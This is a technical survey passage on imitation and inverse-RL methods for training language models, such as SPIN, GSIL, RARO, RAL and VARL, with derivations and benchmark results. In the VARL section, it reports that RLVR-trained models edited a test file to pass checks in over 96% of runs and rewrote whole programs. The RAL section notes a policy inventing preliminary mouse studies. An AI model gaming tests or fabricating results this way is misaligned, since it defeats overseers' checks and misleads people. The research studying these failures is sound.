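A separate reward model helps people find out what a language model was trained to pursue. They can use it to score responses that the policy would never write, and look for bad ones that score highly. They can also compare the reward with the policy's behaviour. If the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, the policy is exploiting a fault in the reward model.

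The implicit reward of an SFT model doesn't allow this comparison, since for any one prompt it carries the same information as the model's own probabilities. If the model learns flattery from the demonstrations, flattering answers also get a high implicit reward, and the reward doesn't show that they depart from what the developers wanted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on such a reward could amplify a model's biases, including false or harmful patterns from its training data. They propose adding occasional feedback from people or fixed rules.

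Maps of token rewards also need careful interpretation. Shifting all the logits in a state by the same amount moves reward between tokens, so two models that write identical text could have different maps. Rewards based on log π_SFT − log π_half avoid this problem, but they depend on the choice of checkpoint.

SFT maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, and its implicit reward is a description derived from the trained model, so it is also misleading to say that SFT trained the model to pursue that reward. Dense-Path REINFORCE, by contrast, does train the final policy on r̂. The two frozen checkpoints together act as a separate reward model, so a developer who keeps both can score any text with the reward used in training.

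## Which other methods do without a discriminator?

Dense-Path REINFORCE scores a response by the log-ratio of its probabilities under two saved copies of a model. SPIN and GSIL use this kind of log-ratio directly in a classification loss that separates demonstrations from the model's own samples. Minimising that loss trains the scorer and the policy together, because they are the same network. Other methods keep a separate reward model but train it only once, or try to make the adversarial game between the reward model and the policy easier to solve.

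### SPIN: training against the previous model

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already gone through SFT. Each round of their method, SPIN, has three steps:

1. The current model, π_old, writes a response y′ to each prompt x in the demonstration set.
2. A copy of it, π, trains on pairs of a demonstration y and a sample y′ to minimise log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = λ[log(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_old(y′|x))].
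3. The trained copy becomes the new π_old, and the next round starts with fresh samples.

The margin m is positive when training has raised the demonstration's log-probability more than the sample's. Suppose λ is 0.1, the demonstration's log-probability rises from −40 to −38, and the sample's falls from −30 to −31. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss falls from log 2, about 0.693, to 0.554. DPO uses the same formula, but a judge chooses the preferred and rejected responses. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the preferred response, even when the model's own answer is equally good.

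The formula comes from a two-player game between a scorer f, trained to score demonstrations higher than samples, and a policy, trained to maximise f minus λ times its KL divergence from π_old. The best policy for a given f is proportional to π_old · exp(f/λ). If f is restricted to the form λ log(π/π_old), the best policy is π itself, so training the scorer also optimises the policy. IQ-Learn's softmax removes the inner optimisation in much the same way.

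Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training stops when the model matches the demonstrations. At that point y and y′ come from the same distribution, so m averages zero for any new model. The loss is convex, so its average can't be lower than its value at m = 0, which the unchanged model already achieves. If the distributions differ, the old model is no longer optimal for some value of λ. They assume that the model can represent the demonstrators exactly, an assumption that Rohatgi and colleagues drop.

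On average, the first step of a round is an ordinary SFT step, because the samples have no effect until the margins differ. Every margin starts at zero, so every pair has the same weight and the samples' gradients cancel, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem about linear losses.

### Is self-play adversarial?

SPIN is non-adversarial in the sense used here, although Chen, Deng and colleagues call its two models players and compare it to GANs and GAIL. In each round, the old model stays fixed and the new one is trained by supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, so there is no min-max problem and no second network to train. SPIN does need samples from the model.

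One weakness of adversarial training remains, because the target moves between rounds. With enough data and complete optimisation, a round produces a policy proportional to

π_old · (π_expert/π_old)^(1/λ)

In the earlier case, the expert writes "It is" 60% of the time and "It's" 40%, while the policy does the reverse. With λ = 1, the policy matches the expert exactly after one round. With λ = 0.1, the first round raises the policy's probability of "It is" from 40% to 99.95%, and the next overshoots even further in the opposite direction. When there are two possible responses, each complete round multiplies the error in the log-odds by 1 − 1/λ, so the rounds converge only if λ is above ½.

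Chen, Deng and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the last. The early rounds must therefore have relied on stopping well short of the optimum, with a low learning rate and two passes over the data.

### What SPIN achieved

The main experiment used a version of Mistral-7B that had gone through SFT on about 200,000 dialogues. SPIN reused 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. The paper describes the demonstrations as human, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues. The average below covers six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

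| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |

More SFT on the same data didn't help, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain. Training for longer within the first round also failed to match the second round, which suggests that fresh samples were useful. But the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 60.92 to 59.99 over the four rounds.

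Sampling took a modest share of the running time. On eight A100 processors, generating responses took 1.45 hours per round. Training took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 hours in each later one, because the later rounds also reused the previous round's samples.

### GSIL: imitation as classification

SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the demonstration becomes less likely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, observed this in training and designed GSIL to prevent it. Their derivation has four steps:

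1. Start with the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_expert), which penalises the model for writing what the expert wouldn't. Computing it requires the expert's probabilities, which are unknown.
2. Add and subtract log π_old. The problem becomes maximising E_π[log(π_expert/π_old)] − KL(π‖π_old), which is reinforcement learning with a density ratio as the reward.
3. Estimate the ratio by classification. If a classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from an equal number of samples from π_old, its ideal logit is log(π_expert/π_old).
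4. Replace the classifier's logit with f = β log(π/π_old) + γ. This is possible because the best policy in step 2 is π_expert, so its log-ratio to π_old is the reward.

The loss for a demonstration y and a sample y′ is then

log(1 + exp(−f(y))) + log(1 + exp(f(y′)))

As with SPIN, only the language model trains, and it needs samples from the previous version of itself. The difference is that GSIL judges each response separately. The table compares two ways of reaching the same margin, with λ and β both set to 0.1:

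| Change in log-probability | SPIN loss | GSIL loss, γ = 0 | GSIL loss, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.627 |
| Demonstration +2, sample −1 | 0.554 | 1.243 | 1.504 |
| Demonstration −2, sample −5 | 0.554 | 1.272 | 1.345 |

SPIN's loss is the same in the last two rows. With γ = 0, GSIL's loss is slightly lower in the row where the demonstration becomes more likely, but in both rows it is lower than at the start. GSIL's loss therefore discourages a fall in the demonstration's probability but does not rule it out.

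With γ = 1, the preference reverses. Xiao, Li and colleagues interpret γ as weighting demonstrations more heavily, by a factor of e^γ, but their printed loss omits that factor. At the start of a round, raising γ from 0 to 1 reduces the upward push on a demonstration from 0.5 to 0.27 and increases the downward push on a sample from 0.5 to 0.73. They found that larger γ improved accuracy, so the improvement needs a different explanation. In their experiments, demonstrations did become more likely under all the GSIL losses they tried, while under SPIN they became less likely than at the start.

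The link to the reverse KL divergence is also weaker than the derivation implies. GSIL allows other classification losses, such as KLIEP, which is −f(y) + exp(f(y′)). With β = 1 and γ = 0, the second term is the average of π/π_old over samples from π_old, which is always 1 because the probabilities under π add up to 1. Only −log π(y|x) and a constant remain, so this version of GSIL is SFT, which minimises the forward KL divergence. The loss and β therefore determine what the model learns when it can't match the expert, whichever divergence the derivation started from.

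Xiao, Li and colleagues tested GSIL on a Mistral-7B model, using the preferred responses in a dataset called UltraFeedback as demonstrations. HumanEval, in the table below, is a set of 164 programming problems:

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.13 | 26.82 | 6.25 |
| SPIN | 28.63 | 31.70 | 6.47 |
| GSIL, logistic loss | 31.84 | 36.58 | 6.89 |

GSIL's advantage over SPIN on HumanEval amounts to eight problems. Two further rounds of GSIL raised its HumanEval score to 42.15 but lowered its GSM8K score to 30.51. SPIN gained only half a point on GSM8K in this comparison, but more than eight in the first round reported in its own paper, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the dataset. Dense-Path REINFORCE later beat both methods on Arena-Hard.

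These demonstrations contained preference information. For each prompt, GPT-4 had scored four responses from different models, and the dataset uses the highest-scoring one as the preferred response. GSIL never trains on the rejected responses, but it benefits from the selection. A company with a single unranked response per prompt might see smaller gains.

The safety results are limited in a different way, because a win doesn't necessarily mean the model understood the problem. On Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, GSIL won about 60% of comparisons with the preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4. In one example, a user asks for an executive's home address, and the GSIL model replies that it isn't sure what the user means. This evasive reply is safer than SPIN's offer to look up the address, and GPT-4 preferred it.

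### DIL needs preference pairs

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, extend the density-ratio idea to preference data. Their method, DIL, treats the preferred responses as the expert's and uses the rejected ones to represent a reference model. This is a different input from demonstrations, because someone has to compare two responses to every prompt. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the default loss is

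−π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) + ½(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))²

Training with DIL needs neither a reward model nor new samples. The DIL paper shows that DPO corresponds to another way of estimating the same density ratio. Rejected responses aren't random samples from the reference model, because a judge rejected them for being worse. If they were random samples, the DIL variant that uses the KLIEP formula above would reduce to SFT on the preferred responses.

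Whole-response ratios can also become very large. If the log-probability of a 200-token response rises by 0.05 per token, its ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A few long responses could dominate the printed loss, which does not adjust for length.

DIL nevertheless did well on maths, where preference training often lowers scores. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scored 48.98 with DIL, 46.32 with SFT and 38.67 with DPO. Mistral-7B scored 32.19 with DIL, 28.13 with SFT and 21.76 with DPO, though another preference method, KTO, reached 36.58. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues attribute DIL's advantage to a smaller fall in the likelihood of the preferred responses. In a summarisation test with Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 preferred DIL's output to the dataset's preferred summary 60% of the time, compared with 58% for DPO.

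### Training a separate reward model once

A developer who wants a reward model to inspect or reuse can train one on demonstrations without adversarial training. One way is to train a classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's samples, and then freeze it. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) argues that this is likely to fail when the demonstrations come from people or from a stronger model, because the classifier can succeed by recognising the demonstrator's phrasing or formatting, which are poor measures of an answer's quality.

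They use the following procedure instead:

1. Fine-tune the initial model, π₀, on the demonstrations to get π_SFT.
2. Sample responses from both models.
3. Train a classifier with π_SFT's responses as positive examples and π₀'s as negative examples, then freeze it.
4. For each new prompt, sample several responses from π_SFT and return the one with the highest score.

Both sets of examples come from closely related models, so there are fewer irrelevant differences for the classifier to learn. The method assumes that SFT moved the model in the right direction and that moving further in that direction will help. The reward model is trained once, and the last step doesn't change the policy.

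The tests used GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness, with demonstrations written by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the responses. Those selected with this reward model beat plain SFT's 68% to 18% on harmlessness and 93% to 3% on helpfulness, with the rest tied. Against responses selected with a reward model trained on preferences, they won 42% to 23% on harmlessness but lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness. Because GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, some of the gain over SFT may reflect the judge's preference for its own style. The comparison between reward models is less affected if the judge favours brevity or caution equally in both, but the preference-based model was not trained on GPT-4's text, so a preference for GPT-4's style could still favour the other model.

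An ideal classifier in step 3 would output log(π_SFT(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). This ratio can already be computed from the two language models, much as Dense-Path REINFORCE computes its reward from two checkpoints. A separate classifier can therefore help only by generalising differently from the ratio it estimates. Razin and colleagues' results make this plausible, since their explicit reward models generalised better to paraphrases than implicit ones. Comparing the classifier with the raw log-ratio on the same sampled responses would test this directly.

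More recent work also separates the reward from the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) learns reward models by IRL, then trains a policy on them with updates scaled by task difficulty. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, keep a discriminator but restrict it to a small set of features of the whole response, so that people can interpret the reward. They report improvements from using the reward to rerank finished responses and from using it in adversarial reinforcement learning, both with and without a prior SFT stage.

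### Learning the reward and the policy together

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) look for the reward r whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood, rather than fixing the reward before training the policy. The best policy maximises the reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, so it is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β).

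If r can be any function, every policy that gives some probability to each response has this form. The best achievable likelihood is then the same as in SFT. The method can differ from SFT only if something limits the reward or if training takes a different path. Li, Li and colleagues illustrate the first case with three possible responses, a uniform reference model and a single demonstration. SFT puts all the probability on the demonstrated response. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2 and β is 1, the new method gives it about 79% and each of the others about 11%. (Their table prints probabilities that add up to more than 1, so these figures use the corrected formula.)

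Li, Li and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to a min-max problem, and they propose two algorithms. The first, RFT, trains a reward model to score demonstrations above the current policy's samples, then updates the policy on the new reward. RFT still trains two models against each other, although the reward model isn't trained as a classifier. The second, IRFT, expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so it compares demonstrations with samples from earlier versions of the model. They note that IRFT is closely related to SPIN, which links self-play to maximum-likelihood IRL. They also prove that their algorithms converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this doesn't guarantee that they find the best policy.

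Their experiments used models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They report that the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 59.47% to 61.03%. In a separate test, they trained only on the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, then compared the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses to new prompts. The SFT model gave the rejected responses higher probability, while the models trained with the two new methods gave the preferred ones higher probability. Neither method used rejected responses in training, so the models seem to have learned something about quality from the contrast with their own samples that the SFT model did not.

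### Demonstrators who are not optimal

SPIN and GSIL train a model to reproduce the demonstrations, including the demonstrators' mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead use several imperfect demonstrators to work out what an optimal one would do. For each demonstrator k, someone has to specify a bound εₖ on how far that demonstrator's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function that satisfies all the bounds, and these functions form the feasible reward set.

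Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards that are never negative and add up to 1. One demonstrator always writes A and earns a reward within 0.2 of the best possible. Another always writes B and earns a reward within 0.1 of the best possible.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Shortfall of A | Shortfall of B | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | no |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
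| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | yes |

In the second row, the method could prefer an answer that nobody demonstrated, which SFT on the same data would never do if it could fit the data exactly. The third row shows that the bounds also allow equal rewards, which make every answer optimal, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules for choosing a reward from the set.

For small problems, the bounds form a set of linear constraints, so the method needs no discriminator or adversarial training. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards that satisfy these constraints. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are nearly right if some weighted mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their declared bounds are small. A second theorem requires enough variety among the demonstrators that every badly wrong reward violates at least one bound, but none of them has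 to be nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which the first theorem guarantees that their own method's error is as small as desired, while maximum-entropy IRL and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error.

For larger problems, they developed an offline version that represents the reward with a trained function. They tested it by fine-tuning a language model and report that it outperformed the baselines. The bounds are easiest to set for tasks such as maths problems, where a program can check the answers and measure how often each demonstrator is wrong. For essays or advice, a developer would have to estimate the bounds. A bound that is too loose leaves many wrong rewards in the set, while one that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

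## Why did adversarial training return in 2025 and 2026?

SFT, SPIN and GSIL all use the probability that the model gives to a demonstrated response. This is easy to compute when the demonstration contains everything the model should write, but many datasets pair a question with a finished answer and leave out the working. A reasoning model writes a trace, z, in which it tries out ideas, and then an answer, a. If the data gives the product of two four-digit numbers without the multiplication steps, SFT trains the model to state the product straight away, which small models can rarely do.

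Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, express the difficulty as a formula. The probability of answer a to question q is

π(a|q) = Σ_z π(a,z|q)

and the sum runs over every possible trace, which is far too many to enumerate. SPIN and GSIL would need the same sum, because their log-ratios contain this probability. Token-level IQ-Learn has a related problem. The expert's text contains no trace, so a model that matched it token by token would never write one.

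A critic avoids the sum over traces because it doesn't use the policy's probabilities. It scores only the answer, and reinforcement learning then makes the traces that led to high-scoring answers more likely.

### Is missing reasoning the reason the papers give?

The lack of reasoning in demonstrations only partly explains the return of adversarial training, even for RARO and RAL, the two systems that best fit that explanation. Both papers start from the lack of a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning, but it doesn't work for tasks such as analytical writing or experimental protocols, which have no verifier. SFT is a poor substitute on these tasks because the demonstrations don't include the reasoning. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, which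 introduces RAL, makes a similar point about TextGAIL, which mixed demonstrations into the policy's training batches. Doing this with a reasoning model would require expert reasoning traces.

Other adversarial systems from the same period were built for different reasons. VARL already has a verifier and uses a discriminator to teach style. R-AIRL trains on complete expert traces. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses Generative Adversarial Distillation to copy a proprietary model whose token probabilities are unavailable. All of these projects have plenty of examples but lack part of the reward they need.

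Critics have also become more capable. TextGAIL's discriminator was a small text classifier, while RARO's critic can reason at length before giving a verdict. Experiments with RARO and RAL show that both depend heavily on the critic's ability.

### RARO: a critic that compares two answers

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) uses one language model in two roles. A training round has five steps:

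1. The model writes 16 traces for each question, each ending in an answer.
2. With a different prompt, the same model acts as the critic. It receives the question, the expert's answer and one new answer, but not the new answer's trace. After reasoning about them, it picks the answer it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The new answer earns 1 if the critic mistakes it for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
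4. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie (0.5 on poetry) and 0 for a mistake. Half of its training pairs come from a replay buffer that stores all earlier answers.
5. A single update trains both roles with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output's reward with the average for its group and reinforces the outputs that did better.

Cai and colleagues derive the contest from maximum likelihood. As in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, they look for the reward whose best policy gives the expert's answers the highest likelihood. Finding that reward requires only expert answers and samples from its best policy, so they don't need to compute the sum over traces. RARO is therefore an indirect way to maximise the likelihood that SFT can't compute. The derivation assumes the policy is the best one for the current reward, but in practice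 the policy takes only a small step each round. It also assumes a critic that scores one answer at a time, but Cai and colleagues switched to comparing pairs because single scores became noisy as the policy improved.

The tie option reduces this noise further. If two answers are equally good, a critic that has to choose can only guess, which makes the policy's reward random. Guessing earns the critic 0.5 on average and declaring a tie earns 0.55, so the critic gets a higher expected reward from a tie unless it is more than 55% sure of its choice. When all 16 answers to a question tie, they all earn 0.6, so none beats the group average and the policy gets no update from that question. A critic that always declares a tie therefore stops the policy from learning.

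Cai and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. Without reasoning, the critic always returned a tie. Without the replay buffer, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually defaulted to ties. On maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these two versions scored 35.9% and 35.4%, about the same as SFT at 35.7%, while the full system scored 41.3%. Removing the pairwise comparison lowered the full system's score to 36.9%, removing the tie option lowered it to 38.6%, and using separate networks for the policy and critic lowered it to 39.4%. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the drops from removing the tie option and separating the networks could be noise.

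Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models that had gone through instruction tuning but not reasoning training. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 maths problems. For poetry, the demonstrations were published poems, and GPT-5 compared each new poem with the original. The table gives accuracy, or for poetry the percentage of comparisons won:

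| Task and model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | RL-Logit | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 40.4 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0 | 34.2 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 36.9 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO beat every other verifier-free method but scored below RLVR. Iterative DPO is close to SPIN because it starts from the SFT model and trains it to prefer the expert's answer to its own. Its poor maths scores suggest that self-play on answers alone doesn't make up for missing reasoning.

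The Countdown model learned to try a combination, reject it as too high or too low, and try another. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. The SFT model's accuracy stayed at 40.7% at every limit because it had learned to answer without working through the problem. On DeepMath, SFT left the 7B model slightly below the 44.2% it scored before training.

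These results show what happens when reasoning is missing, but DeepMath does include example reasoning traces. The researchers discarded them for every method because RARO isn't designed to use them, so it is unknown whether RARO would beat SFT on the full traces. They did test SFT on explanations that the untrained model wrote for the expert answers. This scored 48.6% on DeepMath at 7B, better than SFT on the answers alone, but only 12.5% on Countdown.

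The critic remained useful after training, unlike an ideal GAIL discriminator, which ends up scoring everything equally. When the 7B model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. But the critic is still far from a verifier. In the ablation study, it labeled about 70% of comparisons as ties, although the trained policy solved only 41% of the problems, which suggests that many wrong answers received the reward for a tie.

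### RAL: a judge's probability as the only reward

RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning) uses a separate judge, which can be much larger than the policy. Its training loop is simpler than RARO's:

1. The policy writes several traces and answers for each prompt. Badly formatted outputs get a reward of zero.
2. The judge receives the question and one answer, without the trace, and produces a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability of A is the policy's reward.
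3. GRPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty towards its starting point.
4. The judge trains as an ordinary classifier on the reference answers and the new ones. It skips this update if its running accuracy is above 75% or 90%, depending on the task, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. After 20 to 50 skipped updates it trains anyway.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for using the judge's probability itself as the reward. If the judge is ideal, the average reward is highest when the Vincze–Le Cam divergence between policy and expert is lowest. This divergence is, up to a constant factor, the χ² divergence that SequenceMatch minimises. The adversarial and non-adversarial methods therefore have closely related targets, although RAL compares whole answers and ignores the traces.

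The correspondence isn't exact during training because each policy update treats the judge as fixed. A short calculation, which neither paper includes, shows that these updates instead follow the gradient of the KL divergence from the expert to an equal mixture of expert and policy. Both divergences have the same minimum, so the difference mainly affects the path training takes to that minimum.

RAL's first three tests have a verifier, but only the RLVR baselines train on it. One task is multiplying two four-digit numbers. Another is Countdown as a coding task, in which the model puts the expression in a small program. The third is working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a way of writing chemical structures as text. The policies are Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively:

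| Task | SFT | RLVR | RAL, judge the same size as the policy | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, accuracy | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) |
| Countdown as code, average reward | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 (32B) |
| Molecular formulas, accuracy | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) |

A Countdown program that runs but fails the test still earns 0.2, so the rewards in that row are higher than the share of problems solved.

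With the larger judges, RAL matched RLVR on the first two tasks, where the small differences between them are within the margin of error. RAL also trained for longer than the RLVR baselines because, according to the paper, it has to learn its reward as well as its policy. The scores come from each run's best result on the evaluation set, so they may be slightly too high for all the methods.

The judge was also given more information than the phrase "reference samples alone" suggests. Its prompt for Countdown lists the rules for a valid solution, and its prompt for multiplication describes the reference class as exact products. In these tasks the judge only had to detect correct answers using the criteria it was given. The prompt for molecular formulas includes no such criteria, and RAL still beat RLVR there by almost 14 points. The paper suggests this is because the judge can rank wrong answers.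 A verifier gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If a model writes eight answers and each has a 10% chance of being right, this happens 43% of the time.

But SFT beat both methods on molecular formulas, despite training only on the answers. Missing reasoning is therefore a serious handicap only on tasks that need written working, such as multiplication. There, the SFT model trained only on the products and ran with reasoning turned off, so its score of 0.5% measures how well it multiplies without writing out the steps.

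The remaining tests concern writing that no program can check. In one, the policy had to write research abstracts without being told that all the references were biomedical. When the judge was trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed varied. The comparison run used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the target field in its prompt and a real abstract alongside each generated one. The reward from the frozen judge kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. This is good evidence for retraining the judge, although a frozen judge that had first been trained on the references would have been a stronger baseline.

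The most ambitious test was to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the proposals' titles. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. To keep training stable, the setup added a replay buffer and computed rewards with a slowly changing average of the judge's weights. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and had to identify the generated one. RAL fooled five language-model judges 35% of the time on average, while SFT and leading commercial models fooled them at most 4% of the time. RAL fooled biomedical researchers 55% of the time (plus or minus 9 points), where guessing would give 50%. The untrained policy had already fooled the researchers 44% of the time.

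Success in this test doesn't mean the abstracts are true. The policy received only a title, yet one of its abstracts describes "preliminary studies" in mice that never took place. Real proposals report preliminary results, so the judge rewards invented ones that look realistic.

### Adding a critic to other sources of feedback

VARL, introduced by Damani and colleagues, multiplies a verifier's result by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. Wrong answers get no reward, and correct ones get more if they resemble the demonstrations. In a bug-fixing test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with RLVR often rewrote whole programs to pass the checks. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the model's edits about as small as human ones.

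VARL also helped when the verifier had a flaw. In one version of the Countdown coding task, the model could pass by editing the test file. RLVR learned to do this, and every run that started from an SFT model with a KL penalty still cheated more than 96% of the time. VARL cheated about 1% of the time and increased the share of problems it really solved from 20% to 60%. Cheating appeared briefly during training but faded, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model. This protection depends on good demonstrations, and 90% of the demonstrations used here were honest.

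Training on the discriminator alone did not raise bug-fixing accuracy and raised Countdown accuracy little, if at all. Damani and colleagues infer that examples make it easy to recognise small edits but not correctness. RAL had the opposite result on nearly the same Countdown task, even with a judge no larger than its policy. Its judge received the rules for a valid solution, a compact view of the answer and demonstrations without cheating, and any of these could explain the difference. Together, the experiments suggest that a critic can replace a verifier only under favourable conditions.

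R-AIRL, from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), tests whether adversarial training helps when the demonstrations include the reasoning. It trains a critic to score the tokens of a reasoning trace, then trains the policy on those scores. The reward is also intended to rank finished solutions and locate errors, similar to rePIRL's model for scoring the steps of a solution.

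R-AIRL counts a policy's trace as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's, so that the critic doesn't merely learn to recognise the expert's style, a risk that Sun and van der Schaar raised. Its negative examples are traces with a different answer and expert traces with errors deliberately added. The paper calls this verifier-free because the check uses only the demonstrations, but on tasks with short final answers, a simple verifier also works by comparing the answer with a correct reference.

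R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of three datasets and three models when the best of three reward types was chosen for each combination. The sparse version, which scores only the end of a trace, won the same seven on its own. The three wins on GSM8K were by 14 to 16 points, while the other four were by less than 2 points and within the margin of error. Scoring every token was less stable. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced accuracy to 38.4%, compared with 85.8% for the sparse version and 70.1% for SFT.

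The learned reward was more consistently useful for choosing between finished solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions improved accuracy over a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The reward also fell sharply near errors planted in correct solutions. With the best model, the largest drop came within about seven tokens of the error 86% of the time, 30 percentage points above chance.

Other researchers describe Generative Adversarial Distillation in conflicting ways. Damani and colleagues class it among methods whose discriminator replaces the verifier. Fanconi and colleagues group it with a related method and say both add the discriminator's reward to a verifier's. If it also uses a verifier, its results wouldn't show that demonstrations are enough.

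### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A program can estimate the sum over traces by sampling, because π(a|q) equals the average of π(a|q,z) over traces z that the model itself writes. The program samples a trace, puts the expert's answer after it, and computes the answer's probability in one pass. Differentiating the average gives an update that needs no critic. The update makes each trace more likely in proportion to the probability of the expert's answer given that trace, and it applies the SFT loss to the answer, weighted by the same probability.

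Another option is to reward log π(a|q,z). Suppose a model writes two traces equally often, and the expert's answer has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The answer's likelihood is 0.5, so its log-likelihood is −0.69, but the average log-probability is −1.20. Training on this reward maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood and penalises traces that make the answer very unlikely.

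Cai and colleagues built their RL-Logit baseline on ideas from two papers that use rewards of this kind, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025). The baseline has two variants, one based on the log-probability of the expert's answer and one on its perplexity, and they report whichever did better.

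RL-Logit was the strongest alternative to RARO on DeepMath, 4 to 8 points behind. Most DeepMath answers are short and have one correct value, so a trace that finds the value also makes the reference answer likely. On Countdown, RL-Logit scored 2.2%, barely above the untrained model's 2.0%. Many Countdown puzzles have several solutions, and a trace that leads to a different one may give the reference expression a low probability, but a critic can accept both solutions. The same applies to poetry, where a good poem need not resemble the reference.

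The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. The log-probability variant multiplies the log-probability by 0.1 and sets a minimum reward of −1. All answers with a log-probability under −10 therefore get the same reward, and GRPO can't learn when all rewards are equal. A 100-token poem would need an average probability of about 90% per token to exceed this minimum, which is unrealistic for original verse. The perplexity variant has no minimum, but it averages over tokens, most of which depend more on the preceding lines than on the trace.

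RL-Logit, as described, also leaves out the SFT part of the update, which could matter on Countdown, where SFT alone reached 40.7%. The DeepMath comparison is therefore informative, but the near-zero gains elsewhere are weak evidence of how well this family of methods can do.

### What each approach costs

A RARO training step took 15% longer than an RLVR step on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic had to learn before it could give useful feedback. Cai and colleagues ran SFT on 8 H100 processors and RARO on 16, or 32 for the 7B model. RAL's judge writes only one token per answer, and developers can discard it after training, but RAL needed a judge about 19 times the size of the policy to match RLVR on Countdown.

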